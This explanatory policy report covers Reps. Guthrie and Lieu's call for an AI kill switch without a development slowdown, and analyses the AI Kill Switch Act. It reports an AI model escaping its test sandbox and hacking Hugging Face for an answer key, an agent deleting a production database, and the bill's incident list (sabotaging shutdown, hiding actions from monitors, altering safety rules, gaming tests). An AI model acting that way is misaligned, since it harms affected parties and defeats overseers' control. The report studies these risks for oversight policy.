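# Guthrie and Lieu on AI: no slowdown, but a power to shut dangerous systems down

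## What happened on October 8, 2026, and what led up to it

On October 8, 2026, U.S. Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, spoke about artificial intelligence at the Tech Summit of Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet that covers Congress. Both said that slowing AI development is not a viable option and that Congress should require AI developers to maintain a "kill switch", a working technical ability to stop an AI system that becomes dangerous. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported the remarks. Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July.

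Less than a month before the summit, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown. President Donald Trump had refused and had also dismissed the need for new legal guardrails on AI. Guthrie and Lieu also rejected a slowdown but asked for a legal requirement.

Guthrie chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation. Three months earlier he had said that Congress needed a workable regulatory framework for AI before the year was out, and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*. Lieu was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Later articles often call him the chair, but House Democrats did not elect him to that post until November 18. In the previous Congress he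 had co-chaired a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He had also studied computer science, which he mentioned when he launched the bill.

### How well documented the remarks are

MeriTalk's article is the main public account of the event, and Punchbowl News does not seem to have published a transcript or recording. It is unclear from the article whether Guthrie and Lieu appeared on stage together, so it is safer to treat their matching answers as separate statements than as a joint position.

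Guthrie backed a requirement that developers be able to shut down dangerous AI systems, but MeriTalk's article gives no ground for saying that he endorsed Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The article opens with both lawmakers "pointing to bipartisan legislation" that would allow such shutdowns, but only Lieu names the bill. Guthrie says, "If it goes rogue, you can stop it," and adds that developers must have the means in place. The words "kill switch" in his quotation are in square brackets, which mark words the reporter supplied. A committee chairman can favour a shutdown requirement and still dislike one bill's penalties or its choice of the department that gives the orders.

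Lieu's half of the agreement needs similar caution, because "is not an option" is MeriTalk's paraphrase of his view on slowing development, and no direct quotation supports it. The paraphrase is believable, since in the same article Lieu presents his bill as a targeted measure that would not dictate how companies build models or prevent them from doing so, and Moran said at the bill's launch that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". But it doesn't show how Lieu would respond to the modest, coordinated slowdown some company heads had in mind, as opposed to a full stop.

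### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and few companies can afford the computing needed to make one. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the material it learns from. Running the trained model to produce answers or take actions is called inference. The distinction matters for any kill switch because a company can stop inference on its own machines, but anyone else who has a copy of the weights can keep running the model.

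A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop more capable models. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to developing the most advanced ones, whether by agreement or by law. People in this debate shift between the two, as MeriTalk's account of Guthrie does. It opens with his rejection of "slowing" AI but then reports his argument against a global pause, which he thought would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China. A pause is stricter than what the industry was then discussing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the most prominent advocate of a slower pace, was not calling for a moratorium. Guthrie's argument against a pause therefore does not necessarily rule out a slowdown.

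In June 2025, Guthrie hoped the Senate would pass a ten-year "AI moratorium", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). That proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, without restricting what developers could build. The moratorium he opposed in October 2026 was on AI itself, so he had not reversed his position.

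When federal law overrides state law on the same subject, lawyers call it preemption. The issue also came up at the summit, where Lieu said he did not oppose state regulation but wanted a consistent federal framework. He noted that states were writing their own rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive law. MeriTalk cited two recent examples. Maryland's governor had announced a framework in September that covered advanced AI systems, and on September 23 Oregon's governor had ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems.

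Guthrie and Lieu both named the lame-duck session as the time to act. Those are the weeks between the November election and January 3, when the outgoing Congress can still pass laws.

### Slowing development and slowing a running system

The word "slow" causes more confusion in this debate than any of the terms above. Lieu rejects slowing AI, but his bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order "a slow down or shutdown" of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the July announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

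The two positions don't contradict each other, because they concern slowing different things. A company might serve a model to millions of customers while it trains a successor. A slowdown in development would affect the successor. The company might train it later, train it with less computing power, or hold it until safety tests caught up. Slowing the running system would affect the model that customers already use. The company would cut the number of answers it gives per minute, the number of people who can reach it, or the number of chips it runs on. Engineers call this throttling. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses the word in the same way. It lists a system's inference rate, user access and computing allocation, but not the training of a successor, among the things a company might have to be able to turn down.

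Throttling a running AI system can also slow the development of new ones, because AI companies increasingly use their current models to help build the next. But throttling and a slowdown are still very different government actions. Throttling responds to something a particular system has done and can end when the danger does, while a slowdown applies to models that do not exist yet.

Congress had another approach available in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The act deals with risk plans, outside audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers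 pushing?*.

### From July to October

The events behind the October remarks began when OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on July 21 and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the breach and to the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The breach gave the sponsors an occasion to introduce the bill and their most vivid example, but the text that Lieu posted has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. On the day the bill was introduced, a White House official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring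 the situation, as Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

By July 28, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the U.S. government for tools to slow AI down if that proved necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Lieu kept to his narrower aim, telling CNBC on August 6 that Congress had to get the kill switch bill "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*).

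In early September the argument moved from staff to chief executives. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). In *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* (Detrow, Kurtzleben and colleagues, 2026), NPR correspondents described the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic resignation as part of a series of alarms that reached a tipping point that weekend.

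The tipping point was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 12 essay in which Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all voiced agreement the same day, to varying extents, but the companies did not yet have a shared plan. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, on access for outside evaluators. Hassabis tied the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body. Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

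Trump rejected the call for a slowdown almost at once. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On September 14 he went further on social media, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, but in milder terms. He said on September 15 that the companies could slow themselves down if they wished, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported those remarks and noted that Lieu was urging support for his bill the same day.

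Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he would offer a kill switch measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Neither chamber had much time. The House planned to leave at the end of that week until early November, and a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

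The White House turned to the companies instead. Trump hosted the chief executives of leading AI firms on September 29 to discuss safety, according to Schildkraut's *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (2026). A voluntary accord followed, but no new legal duty. At a San Francisco technology gathering in early October, venture capitalists and founders were "ebullient" about the administration's hands-off policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

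Guthrie and Lieu spoke nine days after the White House meeting. Lieu mostly repeated what he had said in July, August and September. Guthrie opposed a slowdown, as Trump and Johnson did, and for the same reason as Johnson. But he disagreed with them on legislation. The president had ridiculed new guardrails and the Speaker was content to let the companies police themselves, while Guthrie told the summit that he opposed congressional inaction as well as a moratorium. Two other Republicans, Moran and Kennedy, had already backed a kill switch, but Guthrie chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee.

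The House was in recess, so it could not act that day. Guthrie said that he hoped to "get something done" in the lame-duck session and that any bill would need support from both parties. Lieu also saw a chance to pass targeted legislation then, though he doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI package. Lieu's own bill was outside Guthrie's control because it was before the Homeland Security Committee, where it remained in late November.

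## The case for shutdown powers without a slowdown

Guthrie and Lieu reached the same conclusion from different starting points, and neither has laid out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their public statements, it has four premises:

1. China will not stop developing AI. Guthrie told the October 8 summit that "China's not going to stop" and that lawmakers should therefore ask, "what's the immediate threat?"
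2. A global pause would be hard to enforce, and the United States could end up behind China. This too is Guthrie's claim.
3. The urgent dangers are specific. Guthrie named cybersecurity and bioterrorism, and both men spoke of a system that "goes rogue". Lieu added a system with "capabilities you did not expect", as MeriTalk reported.
4. A power to stop a dangerous system meets those dangers and leaves development alone. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu said in the August CNBC interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted. What Lieu wants is an ability to shut a finished model down if it turns out to carry a catastrophic risk.

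The claims about China and enforcement are arguments against a pause, while the other two support a shutdown power and would hold even if China were willing to stop. So someone can support the shutdown power and still want a slowdown. Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the advocacy group ControlAI, endorsed Lieu's bill as "a great step in the right direction" and said in the same statement that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI needed more work.

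The argument depends most on the claim that the urgent dangers are specific. If the main danger is that capabilities are advancing faster than safety research, as Amodei argued in September, a power over individual systems would not address it. Such a power would also work better against some of the dangers Guthrie listed than others. Switching off a model can stop a cyberattack it is carrying out. It can also stop the model from giving a would-be bioterrorist further help, but it cannot take back instructions the person already has.

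### How Guthrie's position developed

The China premise is the oldest part of Guthrie's thinking. "We have to beat China," he said in June 2025, when Broadband Breakfast reported his support for the moratorium on state AI laws. He said the country already had two of the four things this required, brainpower and capital, but still needed energy and the right regulatory structure. He said much the same in April 2026 at a breakfast held by The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican policy group.

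Guthrie told a broadband industry meeting that whoever controls AI and the flow of data will be "the super power", and that only the United States or China could do it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S.* (2026). This helps explain why he is so unwilling to slow AI development, since even a short delay looks reckless if the race has one winner and second place is worth little.

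*Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, which Broadband Breakfast republished in February 2026, is Guthrie's fullest statement of his position. He wrote it for a 2025 policy review, so it predates the summer's incidents. Dominance meant that American companies should develop AI and put it to use at scale. Deployment meant building the energy and broadband that AI needs and spreading its benefits in fields such as health care and driving. "We are in a race with China to innovate," Guthrie wrote. He thought regulation had stifled Europe's technology companies, and he expected a patchwork of state laws to do the same to American ones.

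In the essay, Guthrie wanted "narrowly tailored protections" against harms that existing law missed. His model was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. He also wanted protections for children online and a national privacy law. He did not mention a shutdown power or say that a developer could lose control of its own system.

At a Politico summit on September 16, four days after Amodei's essay, he said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to copy American limits on frontier AI, MeriTalk reported. But he acknowledged serious concerns about AI's growing power and accepted that the United States could adopt safeguards, as long as it did not lose its position against China. He also objected that European-style rules would give a few leading developers too much regulatory power and make it harder for other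 companies to compete. Those remarks appear in Digi24's *Avertismentul unui congresman*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting.

Three weeks later he opposed both a moratorium and congressional inaction. His view of China had not changed since 2025, but he now also wanted safeguards against cyberattacks, bioterrorism and a system out of control. The Hugging Face breach is the obvious explanation for the change, though MeriTalk does not quote him giving it. His method was still to identify a particular harm that the law misses and write a narrow rule for it. A kill switch requirement fits that method better than a licensing system would.

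### Lieu's reasons

Lieu gives most of his reasons for wanting a kill switch in an opinion article of August 14, *AI is already too powerful* (2026). He begins with the Hugging Face breach. The model under test escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to contain the experiment, and went after the answer key on Hugging Face's servers. Lieu writes that the model was "just trying to finish its homework", which he thinks should worry people more than malice would.

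He draws three lessons. Advanced models pursue a task relentlessly. A sandbox built to contain one of them failed, and containment will get harder as models improve. And since this model did so much damage without ill intent, a model that someone deliberately directs at a target could do worse.

A worry about unpredictability underlies all three. When Lieu tried an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, he opened a new email account for it because he could not tell what it would do with his real one. He writes that if he sent his son to buy milk with too little money, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank. An agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense. Lieu also cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. If developers cannot foresee what their systems will do, they need a safeguard that does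 not depend on foresight, which an off switch is meant to provide.

Lieu also answers the objection that the government already has the tools it needs. He points to the Commerce Department's June 12 directive against the two Anthropic models. He says officials had to improvise with a trade law that set no risk thresholds and offered no option between leaving a model alone and cutting it off worldwide. In his words, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His bill would have the government restrict a system first and shut it down only as a last resort. This is probably his best argument, because it rests on an actual event. But it supports the case for clear procedure better than the case for a new power, since Washington got the models taken offline without a new statute.

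Lieu compares AI systems to factories, subways and jet skis, which have kill switches, and to contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, which federal agencies pull from the market. On CNBC he used car crash testing as the comparison instead, which fits less well because crash tests happen before a car goes on sale. His shutdown power would apply to a model already in use, much like a recall.

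Speaker Johnson said on September 13 that Congress was less qualified than the industry to write AI rules. Lieu replied that members don't need to be computer science majors to see why it should be possible to turn off a rogue system. He added that by Johnson's standard, Congress could never legislate on medicine or airplanes, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*.

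China plays a small part in this argument. In a July interview with The Hill, which his office reposted as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), Lieu said Congress had to balance guardrails against innovation amid the race with China. In August he wrote that he wanted America to lead. Neither statement includes Guthrie's argument that American restraint would be naive.

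### Moran and the argument about brakes

Moran's argument doesn't rely on China either. He thinks AI should keep advancing, and he treats progress as good in itself and human control as a duty that comes with it. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," he said when he and Lieu introduced the bill.

Some of the bill's supporters go further and argue that a kill switch would speed AI up. Mark Beall, who heads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said in the July announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that brakes "are the reason cars go fast". Lieu used nearly the same line in August. Beall argued that developers who can monitor their agents and shut them down will release products faster, enter markets where mistakes are more serious, and win customers from competitors who can't.

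Beall had made a related argument to lawmakers in June 2025, when he blamed a "regulatory overcorrection" for the country's shortage of nuclear energy. He suggested that sensible guardrails now could keep AI from the same fate, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. In this argument, the benefit of guardrails is avoiding a backlash after a disaster.

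Both arguments are plausible, but Beall offered no evidence for the commercial one. If customers would pay more for a system with a dependable off switch, developers already have a reason to build one, and the case for a law has to rest on developers who still wouldn't. Brakes let a driver go faster, but they have little to do with how quickly the manufacturer designs its next model. The comparison with cars therefore applies more to the use of AI than to its development, which Guthrie and Lieu refuse to slow.

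Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that advanced models should never go into use without a reliable off switch. Under a requirement that strict, a company that could not yet build such a switch would have to delay its release.

### What the 86% poll measured

Lieu's August article cites polling in which 86% of voters "support requiring AI companies to maintain this capability". The figure is correct, but the statement put to respondents was looser: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans.

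The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. It used opt-in online panels and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The item that drew 86% support mentioned no duty on companies, government order, cost or opposing argument. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the item "did not specify a mechanism". Other questions included the critics' case. For example, 59% of respondents supported government safety testing when they read that it might slow American AI and give officials too much influence over companies. The 86% result is good evidence that voters like the idea of an off switch, but weak evidence of their views on H.R. 9917.

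The institute designed and ran the survey itself, and its account names no outside client. TIME has described it as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. It also seems close to the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's backers. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, on an earlier survey, the network's Beall refers to "our polling". Verasight, a different firm, got a similar result that month with a question that did mention the government. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 80% of adults favoured letting federal authorities block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

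The public gives less support to Guthrie and Lieu's opposition to a slowdown than to shutdown powers. In the institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. But voters seem not to favor a halt. Given a choice between mandatory guardrails and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, the institute's respondents preferred guardrails by 66% to 21%.

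### Where Guthrie and Lieu differ

Guthrie and Lieu disagree most clearly about state law. Guthrie sees a patchwork of state rules as a threat to American leadership. Lieu wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and in July he called it "a little dangerous" to set a maximum when nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. In November he used the patchwork as leverage, asking industry whether it would prefer one federal rule or fifty state ones, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

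Guthrie and Lieu also differ on how much Congress should attempt at once. In July Guthrie wanted a regulatory framework. Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch first, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His approach looks like a judgment about what can pass, since he and Obernolte also have a bill that combines more than 20 earlier AI proposals.

Lieu has been consistent on timing. In August he wanted his bill passed by the end of the year, and on November 9 he said it could still be done in a lame-duck session. Guthrie's statements are harder to reconcile. On July 1 he wanted a framework before the end of the year. On September 16 he said that a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails might not come until 2027, because "a bill of that magnitude needs work" and he did not want to rush it through a lame-duck session. On October 8 he hoped to "get something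 done" in a lame-duck session.

The most likely explanation is that Guthrie had a different bill in mind in October. In September he was talking about a large bill. The FRONTIER Act fits that description because it would create a new under secretary of commerce, who could license outside organizations to assess AI companies, as WLRN reported. In October he spoke only of "something" and urged lawmakers to concentrate on specific risks. He could think that a large bill needs another year but a small one does not. However, he did not say on October 8 that he meant a small bill, and he had already changed his timetable once, between July and September, so he may have changed his mind again.

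Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu's party will control the House in January, so the lame-duck session is Guthrie's last chance for now to move a bill as chairman.

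## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu presents his bill as a targeted measure. The July 13 draft he posted is 15 pages long and would add a single section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the bill's powers through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps government and industry defend their networks.

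The version that Lieu and Moran introduced may differ from the draft in places. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the introduction, under the same long title, ten days after the date stamped on the draft. A summary of the introduced bill on the tracking site PolicyRisk gives the same thresholds, deadlines and maximum fines, so any late changes were probably small. But the wording could still differ, and some of the bill's effects depend on a word or two.

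### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill would apply to a "covered entity" that runs a "covered technology". In the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered technology is an AI system whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. The Secretary determines the figure. A developer that paid less by training a model on its own chips could still exceed the threshold. The draft's definition of an AI system also includes software and hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, so it includes agents as well as their underlying models.

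Because the bill's threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with prices. If a model took 40 million hours of chip time to develop, the bill would cover it at $3 an hour, for a total of $120 million, but not at $2 an hour, for a total of $80 million. The draft doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, or whether abandoned training runs and smaller experiments count toward the total.

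To be a covered entity, a company must meet three conditions:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the preceding calendar year.

The first condition covers companies that build systems on top of frontier models as well as those that train the models. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that this made the bill broader than the AI safety bills that states had passed. Bhargava did not expect it to cover an ordinary business that uses a product that includes ChatGPT, because few companies would meet the revenue condition. Such a business would also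 lack the technical access to build the controls. Bhargava said some customers already ask AI vendors for similar controls in their contracts, which slightly supports Beall's claim that a dependable off switch helps to sell AI.

The second condition leaves out a company that doesn't let anyone else use its models. It may also leave out a company that only publishes model weights for others to download, since a download is not obviously an interface or a hosted service.

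The revenue condition is based on the previous calendar year, so newcomers would get a grace period. If a start-up released its first large model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December, it would not become a covered entity until January 2028. A company that already qualifies through one system would probably get no grace period for a new model, because its duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which most naturally includes the new model.

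The draft also exempts any entity that operates a covered technology, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. This exemption has little effect while the revenue condition is set at $500 million, because hardly any university or hobbyist earns that much from an AI system. It would matter if that threshold were lowered.

The figure could fall, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The draft lists what the Secretary must consider:

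- the burden of compliance on small businesses
- the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities
- what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available
- any other factor the Secretary finds relevant

The list sets no upper or lower limit on the thresholds. A Secretary could lower them to cover much smaller companies, or raise them until the law covered almost nobody, though the update cannot remove the exemption for noncommercial users. Because a Secretary could change much of the narrowness that Lieu advertises, Guthrie, who wants narrow rules, might reasonably ask for firmer limits.

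The Secretary could not change what counts as an emergency, because Congress itself would set the list of incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would decide which security incidents the bill covers, as well as which companies and models, but the draft lets the agency redefine only the companies and the technology.

### What companies would have to maintain

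The main duty would come through a second rule, also due within 90 days of enactment. It would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

A company must be able to suspend access when there is a risk of a serious incident that would justify an emergency order, or of a breach of the law or the system's terms of service. That is a lower threshold than the rest of the bill sets. But outside an emergency order, the draft requires only the ability to suspend access, and does not oblige a company to suspend an account because the Secretary has identified it.

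The draft does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The term presumably does not mean destroying the model, since a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights.

The company would hold all of these controls. Homeland Security would send an order, and the company would carry it out. As Anadolu Agency explained in July, the bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers or create a single shutdown button in a government building.

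Throttling is missing from the four required abilities, although most descriptions of the bill include it. It appears in a separate list of measures that the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the rule. Those measures are:

- throttling the system
- disabling or restricting one of the system's capabilities
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or to an earlier version

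The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An agency that must consider something may still decide against it, so a rule that required only the four basic abilities would satisfy the draft, provided the Secretary had seriously considered the other measures.

The sponsors' summaries go further than this. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in its July announcement that the bill would require the ability to throttle a system, and Lieu repeated this in his August article. Anadolu Agency also listed cutting a system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities as requirements.

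The difference probably matters little for throttling. AI companies already limit how many requests a customer can send, and a company that can cut off every user can usually slow the traffic too. Disabling one capability is harder, because a developer can't simply remove a skill such as hacking from a trained model without affecting the rest. Backups also take preparation. But these measures would spare the government the all-or-nothing choice Lieu complained about in August. Whether companies had them ready would depend on the Secretary's rule.

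The draft bill would not require companies to test their AI systems before deployment. It mentions testing only in its definitions, to keep events inside a test from counting as emergencies. Companies also would not need a license or government approval to release a model. Some supporters have nevertheless credited the bill with a testing requirement. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page with a script for people phoning their representatives, tells readers that companies would have to "submit systems for mandatory testing before deployment". ControlAI, one of the groups that endorsed the bill, supplied the page's content.

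A company would also not have to prove in advance that its shutdown controls worked. The Secretary would have to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could arrive three months after the binding rule. The department could use its general powers to subpoena documents and open investigations to check a company's controls before an emergency, but the draft does not require it to.

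### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down, or interference with one
- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
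- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. In red-teaming, testers attack a system in a controlled environment, under realistic conditions, to find its flaws. The exclusion could be hard to apply to an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test.

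The draft gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario. A system might disobey its developer or operator in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting. It might change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights. The list begins with the word "including", so other cases could qualify.

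Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so the Secretary can step in when a system has escaped control but has not yet hurt anyone. This also makes the definition very broad. If a coding agent secretly rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, it is arguably pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Nobody would expect a shutdown order over that, but on a literal reading the company would have to report it to the government. The sabotage clause is also broad because it does not specify who does the sabotage, so it would seem to cover an employee or intruder who blocked a shutdown as well as an AI system that did.

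The draft would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, whether or not the company used a shutdown control. A company that caught its model hiding its actions from a monitor would have to report this even if it left the model running. Suspending a spammer's account would not by itself require a report. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, instead says a company must report when it uses one of its shutdown controls.

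Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a formal report if a system is out of control. The draft does not require the Secretary to wait for the report before issuing an order, but the Secretary would need to learn of the problem some other way, perhaps from a victim, another agency or an early call from the company.

Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Neither would have a veto. The Secretary would then decide whether a covered incident "has occurred". The draft sets no standard of proof for this decision and does not require a judge's approval.

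The draft allows an emergency order only when one of the four listed things "has occurred", so the Secretary could not use this power against a system that had dangerous abilities but had not yet done any of them. Brad Carson's endorsement, however, described a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and the announcement from Lieu's office referred to systems that "can cause" such harm. The draft uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on measures the Secretary must consider when writing the rule for companies.

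Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy". It may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. The word "may" seems to leave room for other steps, so the Secretary could probably order a company to throttle a system even if the rule had not required companies to be able to do so. Lieu has called a shutdown the last resort, but the draft does not require the Secretary to try anything milder first, so a severe enough incident could justify a shutdown as the first step.

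A company that received an order would have three further duties, all "as soon as practicable":

1. Preserve the model's weights and telemetry, meaning the records of how the system has been operating.
2. Tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable.
3. Confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The department would then have to verify what the company reported through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It would also have to report the incident to Congress, naming the company and describing the determination behind the order and the actions it required. The draft sets no deadline for either task. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal open-records laws, so the public might first learn of an order from the notice to users. The draft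 overrides state law only through that exemption and has no general preemption clause, which fits Lieu's view that states should be free to exceed a federal minimum.

A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order, and waiting for the Secretary's answer would not extend that deadline.

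The draft does not specify whether the order stays in force during the court case, so the company would have to ask the judges to suspend it. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them. A mistaken order could therefore last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court blocked it. For a company that earns most of its money from one system, this may be the bill's most worrying feature.

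Companies would have to maintain shutdown controls only once the Secretary had issued the rule, which could come up to 90 days after enactment, but the emergency power does not depend on that rule. If an incident happened in the first weeks, the Secretary could order a company to shut down a system before the company was legally required to be able to do so.

### What a violation would cost

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for violating the bill's general requirements, such as the duty to maintain shutdown controls, and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gave the larger figure as a penalty "per violation", but the fine applies daily, so a company that defied an emergency order for ten days could owe $200 million.

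The effect of the fines would depend on the company's size. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.37 million a day from the technology. A fine of $20 million a day would be nearly 15 times that, and even the smaller fine would exceed it, so such a company could not afford to ignore an order for long.

The leading labs are in a very different position. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year on October 31, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, which drew on the company's IPO filing. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The following comparison divides those figures by 365 to get daily revenue.

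| Company | Revenue per day | $2 million as a share of it | $20 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bill's $500 million threshold | $1.37 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| OpenAI | $137 million | 1.5% | 15% |
| Anthropic | $222 million | 0.9% | 9% |

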